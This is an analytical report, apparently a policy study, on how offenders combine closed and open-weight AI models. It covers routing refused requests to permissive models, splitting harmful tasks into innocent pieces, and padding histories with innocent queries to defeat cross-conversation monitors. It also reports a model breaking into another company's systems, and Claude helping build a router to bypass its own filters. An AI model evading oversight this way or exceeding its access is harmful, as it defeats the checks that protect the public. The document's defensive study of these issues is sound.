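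Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the virus project's later research documents.

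Someone did build a system that sent the refused work to one model and the acceptable work to another. But the competitor's model may also have been closed, and its provider could then have cut the platform off. Anthropic doesn't report how good the substitute's answers were, so the case shows demand for such an arrangement but not how much it helped.

In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used weaker closed models instead of an open one. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the weaker models' help to be mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. If that is right, the filters reduced how much help the researcher got, though they didn't stop the project.

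The remaining three cases needed no second model. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filters allowed the application because the project was about weakening a virus. The filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so they also largely allowed two projects on venoms and toxins, which were new research that could equally lead to medicines.

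Anthropic reports no attack or injury from any of the five, and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It states that it does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### Closed models alongside local ones

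In two other cases in the report, the offender definitely paired Claude with a model running on their own systems. Anthropic doesn't name either local model, but both were presumably open-weight.

A consultant who was probably working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from that feature. The finished platform runs on local models rather than Claude, so the intelligence service kept it when Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, although Anthropic doesn't connect any of them to the platform.

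This division between hard and easy work resembles the one Jones and colleagues tested, but there is no sign that Claude's refusals caused it. An intelligence service has obvious reasons to keep its dossiers off an American company's servers.

In the second case, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected a self-hosted model to the software. Anthropic doesn't explain what that model was for, and reports no use of the software in combat.

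Offenders also combine models for ordinary business reasons. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 dating apps had Claude play thousands of invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 real, paying users. A small model from another developer suggested replies for the human workers mixed in among the invented people, and a third model edited pictures. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, so refusals don't explain why the studio used other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a similar case, in which a Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

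### Open models used alone

The clearest harm from open models used alone is child sexual abuse imagery. *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, examined one dark-web forum. Users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Some AI-generated material shows real children who have already been abused. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

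A closed model adds little to this crime because an open model can completely substitute for it. The open model can make the image itself, which a closed model would refuse to make, and image models are small enough to run on a home computer.

In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with making abuse images using an open image model. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his laptop. Making the images had alerted no one, and investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account for sending such images to a teenager.

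There is less public evidence of hacking with open models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that a Russian military intelligence group used against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family for the commands it needed to collect documents. Google called it the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The model was hosted on Hugging Face's servers, so a company could still have noticed the misuse.

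Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models because dedicated teams monitor them and block abuse. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts, which shows that many attackers use closed models anyway, but others may still avoid relying on them, as Saxe expects.

### Why the record favours closed models

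Suppose offenders commit *c* crimes with closed models and *o* crimes with open ones, and that investigators discover the model's role in a share *d*_c of the first and *d*_o of the second. Open models' share of the recorded cases is then

*o* × *d*_o / (*o* × *d*_o + *c* × *d*_c)

If people commit 400 crimes with open models and 100 with closed ones, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the first group and 50% of the second, the record will contain 4 open-model cases and 50 closed-model cases. Open models will appear to account for 7% of the crimes when the true figure is 80%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But investigators surely identify the model much less often when it is open, because nobody monitors downloaded models.

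Even closed providers have an incomplete view of how their models are used. The virologists' platform used a service that promised not to keep the content of requests. The activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic says it can't see what influence operations do once they go live. It also says it chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, so they aren't a sample of typical misuse.

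Another distortion, according to Hadley, is that uplift becomes observable only after guardrails have failed. If a refusal makes someone give up, there is no crime to count, and the provider can't tell that case from one where the person switches to an open model.

Mixed pipelines should be especially hard to find, because the closed model's developer receives only the harmless requests. Anthropic could describe the platform for virologists, the Malian system and the jamming software in detail because the people building them had Claude write the software. Someone who copied text by hand between a chat window and a model on a laptop would not have left Anthropic comparable evidence. The small number of recorded mixed pipelines is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

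Some misuse of unrestricted models may become more visible. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two companies that sell online access to models whose refusals have been removed. Such companies could keep records, but it is unclear whether they would look for crimes or report them.

### GLM-5.3 and the October vulnerabilities

The best-known argument about this record concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic warned about its hacking ability on 29 September, and on 6 October Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings looked exaggerated. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the central observation that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert went further and suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April.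 In his view, security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

A premise of the argument is that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close on one test that Blanco cites, producing exploits in 50 of 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, but not on others.

The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence that criminals haven't used GLM-5.3 for moderately serious attacks, because the public would probably not have known by early October. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that such attacks were happening, and a 90% chance that none would have been attributed yet if they were. Seeing no attributions should lower their 50% estimate only to about 47%. But Lambert's main target was the prediction that open models would cripple computer infrastructure. A month without such damage is stronger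 evidence against that prediction, because people would notice the damage whichever model was responsible.

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Severe flaws in GitLab, a service that stores companies' code, were also revealed during this period, which some people called "Black October".

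In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument, but with some nervousness. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and that some AI safety researchers had described the coming instability reasonably. The chaos had so far been limited to the people who run large digital products. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. To use Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

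PHP2Shell is weaker evidence about open models than its timing suggests. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. As far as is known, then, defenders found them with closed models. The case shows that AI can find critical flaws in software that much of the web depends on, but not that anyone did so with GLM-5.3.

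On the attacks that followed, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, with no sign of mass exploitation. A decoy records what an attacker did to it, but that record usually can't show whether a model wrote the attack, let alone which one. Epoch AI's results with Firefox make open models a plausible tool at this stage, but for now that is an inference from an experiment.

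The disclosures made AI-driven hacking look more serious, but they did not show how much open models had contributed. So Lambert's observation about GLM-5.3 and the safety researchers' concern were both still defensible at the end of October.

Writing down expectations before an event can make such disputes easier to settle. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means may happen. It illustrates them with two invented scenarios. The paper looks for mistakes by developers, governments and model distributors, a group that includes the sites that host unrestricted open models.

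The evidence from a major terrorist attack would also be less biased than today's record. Police would seize the suspects' computers and have a reasonable chance of finding a downloaded model, since it takes up gigabytes of disk space. They might even find a closed model's answers saved next to it.

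## What a closed model's safeguards are still worth

Nobody can count the harmful projects that refusals have stopped, because people who give up leave no record. The example below uses figures invented for this report to show what that number depends on.

### A hundred harmful projects

Suppose there are 100 harmful projects, and two steps matter in each, the hardest openly harmful step and the hardest harmless-looking step. Each step has a difficulty from 1 to 10, and there is one project for every combination. In one project, for example, the openly harmful step rates 3 and the harmless-looking step rates 9.

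A closed model can do every step but refuses the openly harmful ones. An unrestricted open model refuses nothing, but it can only do steps up to difficulty *k*. Alone, the open model completes the *k*² projects in which both steps rate *k* or less. If an attacker uses both models, only the harmful step has to rate *k* or less, because the closed model does the other one. The pair completes 10*k* projects. A closed model without refusals would complete all 100.

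If *k* is 4, the open model completes 16 of the 100 projects alone and the pair completes 40. Refusals therefore prevent only 60 projects, because an attacker who meets a refusal can still use the pair. Considering the two models separately gives 84, which wrongly includes 24 projects that the pair can complete but the open model can't. The closed model helps with those 24 without ever doing anything openly harmful.

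| *k* | Open model alone | Pair | Added by combining | Prevented by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| 8 | 64 | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Combining the models adds 10*k* − *k*² projects. This is largest when *k* is 5, because a much weaker open model can't do most of the harmful steps and a much stronger one rarely needs the closed model's help. The number of projects that refusals prevent, however, falls by ten every time the open model gains a level.

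The fourth column also shows the most a developer could gain by going beyond refusals. If the closed model somehow refused every step of every harmful project, including the harmless-looking ones, attackers would have only the open model, and at *k* = 4 that would prevent 24 more projects. Monitoring, vetting and limits on whole fields are attempts to prevent some of those 24. They also burden honest customers, who ask for the same harmless-looking steps.

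### Tied steps and leaky refusals

The example assumes that an attacker can pass work back and forth between the models. Sometimes that won't be possible, perhaps because the harmless-looking part makes no sense without the harmful part. If no project can be split, the closed model refuses all of them, the pair does no better than the open model alone, and refusals prevent 84 projects after all. If a share *s* of the projects can be split, the pair completes

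*k*² + *s* × (10*k* − *k*²)

With *k* = 4 and half the projects splittable, that makes 28, so refusals prevent 72.

The example also assumes that the two difficulties are unrelated, whereas an ambitious project is probably hard all over. In the extreme case the two ratings are always equal, with ten projects at each level. At the other extreme they always add up to 11, so the hardest harmful steps come with the easiest harmless-looking ones. For *k* = 4 the results are:

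| Projects | Open model alone | Pair | Prevented by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulties unrelated | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| Difficulties always equal | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Difficulties always opposite | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Difficulties unrelated, steps inseparable | 16 | 16 | 84 |

If projects that are hard at one step are also hard at the other, combining the models adds no projects. If they are easy at the other, it adds 40. Refusals prevent 60 projects in both cases, because only the openly harmful step limits what the pair can do. A developer judging what its refusals are worth therefore needs to know how well the best open model does the refused steps, while that model's score on everything else hardly matters.

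By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but was far behind at building exploits. A closed model's refusal to look for flaws therefore now does little to hinder an attacker, who can use GLM-5.3 instead, but its refusal to build the exploit is still a major obstacle.

Two simplifications make refusals look more effective than they are. Some projects have no openly harmful step, and refusals prevent few of those. Many of the workplace tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues split into innocent pieces are like this. Models also fail to refuse some harmful requests. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the same set. If each of the 60 projects depended on one such request, about 5 would get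 through with Astra and about 25 with Sol, though an attacker who can keep trying would do better. Raising the refusal rate from Sol's to Astra's would then prevent about 20 projects, nearly as many as blocking every mixed pipeline, without deliberately refusing harmless questions.

### Buying time

A refusal mostly delays a project, because open models keep improving. Suppose the open model in the example gains one level a month. It matches today's closed model after six months, a lag within the range that researchers have measured in hacking. Ten of the 60 projects become possible at the end of each month, so the average delay is three and a half months.

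The extra time isn't worth much if nothing else changes. But software companies can use it to fix flaws, and an exploit for a fixed flaw works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the update.

Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of time with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model, withheld it from commercial release, and launched Project Glasswing so that defenders could use it first. About 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software took part. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most of these partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and more than 10,000 between them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier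 version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Fixing the rest was much slower. The model rated 6,202 of the open-source flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62%. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The number of patches was low partly because most of the reports were recent and the usual deadline is 90 days, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But it also admits that the volunteer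 maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, which gave defenders a head start of about 20 weeks from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. A flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May would have reached its 90-day deadline on 20 August, roughly a week before the planned release. That left enough time to fix the first large batch of flaws but very little for users to install the fixes. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox later exploited this kind of gap between a fix and its delivery. GLM-5.3 still seemed weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, which gave defenders somewhat longer. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

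The 10,000 flaws can't be counted as 10,000 prevented attacks, because criminals would never have found many of them and defenders could have found some with models that were already public. Still, closing holes in Firefox and wolfSSL before anyone could download a model like GLM-5.3 probably did some good. By comparison, Z.ai gave its security partners a two-week head start, about as long as it takes to patch one flaw found by Mythos Preview.

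Withholding a model also denies attackers its harmless help, which refusals can't do. The benefit is smaller if older closed models remain available. Suppose the public can still use an older closed model that handles harmless-looking steps up to difficulty 8. At *k* = 4, the pair then completes 32 projects, compared with 40 if the best model were public and refused perfectly. Withholding the best model prevents 8 more projects, but it also denies the model to every honest customer. That tradeoff makes sense for a few months while defenders catch up, but much less sense permanently.

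### Monitoring across conversations

In January 2025 an attacker detonated a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, leaving one person dead and seven injured. The attacker had used ChatGPT, reportedly to ask separate factual questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues use the case to argue that a provider has to look at a customer's requests together. They also cite fraudsters who used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter looks harmless until someone notices that the applicant's identity is false.

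In the experiments, a small open model split harmful biology questions into innocent-looking ones, and a detector had to tell these from pieces of questions that closed models readily answer. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the split questions. After training on examples of both attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the split questions.

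Brown and colleagues then changed the detector to keep up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a customer's whole history, which ran to 400 prompts in the tests, and used a language model to judge them as a group. An attacker can defeat a detector that checks only the most recent prompts by asking dozens of innocent questions until the revealing ones drop out of view. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while the smaller trained filter's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

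That is real progress, and the method takes only one extra call to a model. But an attacker who added enough innocent questions could still drive up the number of false alarms, which are already the main problem when attackers are rare. If 100 of a service's million customers were splitting harmful tasks, a detector that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 50 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. In the experiments, a flagged customer gets no more answers. A company could hardly cut off 200 honest customers for each attacker it caught, so in practice a flag would have to start a closer investigation.

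The method also requires the provider to know which prompts come from the same person. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts, or uses stolen access keys as the French-speaking activist did, splits up the prompt history that the detector needs.

Companies can monitor their models more intensively, but this costs more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI introduced it after one of its own models broke into another company's systems, so it isn't mainly meant to catch customers who misuse the model, but it gives some idea of how much a company will spend on monitoring when it is worried enough.

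A mixed pipeline leaves the closed model's monitor with less evidence, but many attackers will try the closed model first. Anthropic found the platform for virologists by following up a single blocked request. A refusal can therefore still be useful even if it sends someone to an open model, provided the company follows it up.

### Vetting customers and restricting whole fields

When a developer can't tell whether a request is harmful, it can try to vet the person making it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of Astra refuses advanced security work, including writing the proof-of-concept exploits that researchers use to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI first gave the full abilities to a group of testers and was expected to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without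 some of the usual safeguards.

In the example, vetting restores all 100 abilities to people with a good reason to have them and keeps the refusals for everyone else. This works well if the vetting is reliable. A criminal who passes the check, or steals the login of someone who has, gets help with the 60 projects that refusals were preventing and doesn't need an open model. Vetted accounts therefore need at least as much monitoring as ordinary ones.

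Honest people without credentials bear most of the burden of a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* adds that ordinary tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may slow down, pause or stop partway. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable exploit-building models, which is easier for a bank than for a volunteer who maintains a software library in their spare time. The volunteer can download GLM-5.3 instead, and so can a criminal. Strict vetting may therefore send honest customers to open models without keeping criminals from using those models.

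Toh and Jain propose that a regulator or an independent body, rather than developers, sort AI systems into three tiers: systems for learning, which anyone may use anonymously; systems for research and development, whose users register as capabilities rise; and frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with every use traceable to someone accountable. They assess each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of its use and its intended purpose, and the highest result decides the tier. This would make vetting more consistent than it is under separate company programmes. But the proposal assesses systems one at a time, and someone with access to a higher-tier system may need only a modest open model from a lower tier for misuse.

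Restricting a whole field is the least selective option, because the closed model then refuses even harmless-looking questions in a field that attackers need. A developer could easily block the field's legitimate uses and still get little protection, as with Anthropic's demonstration system, which refused 99.92% of one set of harmless chemistry questions.

Refusing harmless requests could work better in a narrow field that few customers need but attackers do. Parts of biology may be like this. Programming clearly isn't, because the harmless steps of a cyberattack are ordinary software work, and a company that refused to help with them would lose most of its business. Restrictions are also less of a burden when combined with vetting. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), trusted users can get exemptions from the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons, so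 a vaccine researcher can keep using the model after filling in some forms.

### The case for wide access

Saxe also starts from the fact that attackers have capable open models, and concludes that developers should restrict closed ones less. On this view, a refusal does little to stop an attacker who can use another model, and it takes a tool away from a defender who needs it.

Saxe argues that a new hacking ability isn't obviously bad for safety, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before releasing it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it likes with traditional methods. Saxe also considers attackers unlikely to depend on closed models, where dedicated teams watch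 for them. Saxe therefore wants companies to offer frontier hacking abilities widely in closed models, and to rely on monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to catch misuse rather than on refusing requests in advance.

Some of Anthropic's figures support this. In the three weeks after it launched a tool for scanning company code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. If software owners fix flaws faster when they have the model themselves, then limiting access to a few hundred partners leaves many vulnerabilities unpatched for longer.

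The claim about attackers is the weakest part of the argument, since many attackers have relied on Claude anyway, and Anthropic caught some of them only after they had stolen data. Monitoring would have to become much better to replace refusals.

At *k* = 4, attackers can complete 40 of the 100 projects with the pair while sending the closed model nothing openly harmful. The other 60 need openly harmful help from the closed model. If it stopped refusing but monitoring caught 90% of these, 6 would still succeed, making 46 in all. Defenders with better access would then have to stop more than 6 of the 46 to bring the total below the original 40. That seems achievable in hacking, where a single fix can protect millions of machines. If monitoring caught only half, they would have to stop more than 30 of 70. Wide access is harder to justify in biology, because nobody can distribute a fix for the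 human immune system in two weeks.

The main reply to Saxe concerns timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities become widely available. Glasswing's backlog supports this argument. Flaws had become easy to find but not to fix, so releasing a model to everyone on the same day would have shown attackers many holes that maintainers had no time to close. Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, which directly challenges the idea that monitoring could be enough.

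Saxe wants monitoring, and Anthropic said it intended to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so they disagree mostly about the first few months. The reply to Saxe looks stronger during those months, because the overloaded maintainers would not have fixed flaws faster if more people had been reporting them. Saxe's argument becomes stronger once the first fixes are out and open models are close behind anyway.

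An article in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle. It predicts that everyone will be able to run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments concentrate on security and worry less about mandating guardrails. If the prediction is right, *k* will reach 10 for the abilities that Mythos 5 has today, and refusing to help with them will prevent nothing. But safeguards on those abilities can still be useful this year, and by the time they stop working, closed models will probably have new abilities to protect.

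### When rivals drop their safeguards

Should a developer keep its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones? Leading companies have begun to answer this in their safety frameworks, which set out what protections a dangerous model needs.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause on competitors' safeguards. It says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the risks really have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

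The last condition should stop two closed developers from weakening their safeguards in response to each other until little is left, since neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. It limits a closed developer much less when the competitor publishes open weights. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model counts as more protective.

The third condition matters more, and the 100 projects suggest how to apply it. Suppose an open model reaches *k* = 8. People would reasonably call it comparable to the closed model, yet refusals still prevent 20 projects, and dropping them would let attackers complete all 20. A similar overall score therefore doesn't show that relaxing refusals is safe. The developer would have to compare the models on each refused step and drop refusals only where the open model does equally well. After GLM-5.3, that might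 justify more help with finding flaws but not with building exploits.

OpenAI has so far moved towards stricter safeguards against hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026), published 18 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, rates Astra as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires stronger protection for such models both during development and before release. That requirement may not last. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building.

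In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current policy, in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if another developer has already released similar ones.

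Although Anthropic gave up some commitments, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that its filters, access controls and security measures against chemical and biological weapons stay in place whatever competitors do. For new kinds of these weapons, Anthropic's policy also uses a fixed baseline, a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace rare experts whom a team would have to recruit in that world. Improvements in open models therefore can't make Anthropic's models look harmless by this comparison. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the field in which open models are catching up most visibly, so it offers no equivalent guarantee there.

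Some of the commitments work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that can largely automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong protections, it will match them. Neither promise covers ordinary misuse.

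Anthropic may also justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, even when the industry's total risk is high. It must then publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how much this influenced the decision. If the argument plays a major part, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders test it, including whether it accounts for mixed pipelines. An argument from marginal risk works when the other models are substitutes, but an open model can also be a complement. In the example, a closed model with perfect refusals enables none of the 100 projects when there is no open model. When the open model reaches level 5, the closed model's help with harmless tasks makes possible 25 projects that the open model couldn't complete alone. Up to that point, every improvement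 in open models raises the closed model's share of the risk, so those improvements are a reason for its developer to be more cautious, not to relax.

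## Removing dangerous knowledge from open models before release

Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from removing refusals, but they may be able to release models that never learned how to do the steps that a closed model would refuse. Filtering the training data is the most promising way to do this, and it has worked well for biology in small models. It works much less well when the model is given the missing information, which a mixed pipeline can supply.

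### Refusing and being unable

Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a user who gets past the refusals might still obtain it. Getting past them won't help if the model lacks that knowledge.

Like the pharmacist, a model trained to refuse withholds knowledge it still has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as often being a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. In the example of the 100 projects, refusals in an open model don't reduce *k* for anyone willing to remove them, but *k* would fall if the model actually lacked the knowledge.

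Ordinary questions can't easily distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that retains it but doesn't show it, since both fail to answer. Researchers therefore train the model further on the missing subject and measure how fast the ability returns. If a handful of examples restores it, the model presumably still had the knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. A quick search for listed terms cleared more than 90% of documents without further checks, and a small language model could then judge the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

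Both filtered versions were trained without the documents that the quick search caught in the main training data, about 8.4% of the total. The filtering differed only for a final phase of training on selected text. For one version, everything the search caught was again removed (9.4%), while for the other, the second filtering stage was used and only 5.0% was removed.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original questions were a poor test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% right. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a version that didn't show the options, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance.

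The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, which matters because companies routinely customise open models for harmless reasons.

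O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and they concede that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the main obstacle. The harmless research collection they drew on and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But they admit that nobody knows how good the text has to be.

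Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to keep biology. Their measure was

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well

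For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold, compared with only about 30-fold from dropping whole documents. The model scored around chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model without the relevant knowledge can't recognise what it should decline.

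These trends are encouraging, but they come from small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Filters make mistakes

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous and the rest was useful science. The documents a filter misses could be the bigger problem, because larger models learn more from a few examples.

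Shilov and colleagues instead try to confine the knowledge to a small part of the model reserved for the dangerous subject. Training on a document labeled as covering that subject changes only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero before release. Documents on the subject that were missed in labeling also tend to change mainly the reserved part, since that part already handles it. In a test that treated Spanish as the dangerous subject, 144 million tokens of Spanish were left unlabeled. The rest of the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about one million.

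They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge.

| How they removed biology | Text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Removal after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to a reserved part | 92 million tokens |

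Confining the dangerous knowledge was therefore about as durable as strict filtering and preserved more knowledge of related subjects, but it made training 5 to 6% less efficient.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several removable modules, including one for virology and one for cybersecurity. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted customers through a closed service and publish the weights without the modules. Leaving abilities out of the open version would then cost the developer less, because it could still sell them. The evidence on tampering is weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, however, because Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing abilities with only about half a million tokens. They expect an attacker with more resources to succeed at least partly, even against filtering.

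### Removing knowledge after training

Both filtering and confinement force developers to decide what to leave out before they know how capable the model will be. If they choose badly, they may have to train it again. Developers would find it far more convenient to finish the model, test it and delete any dangerous knowledge they found.

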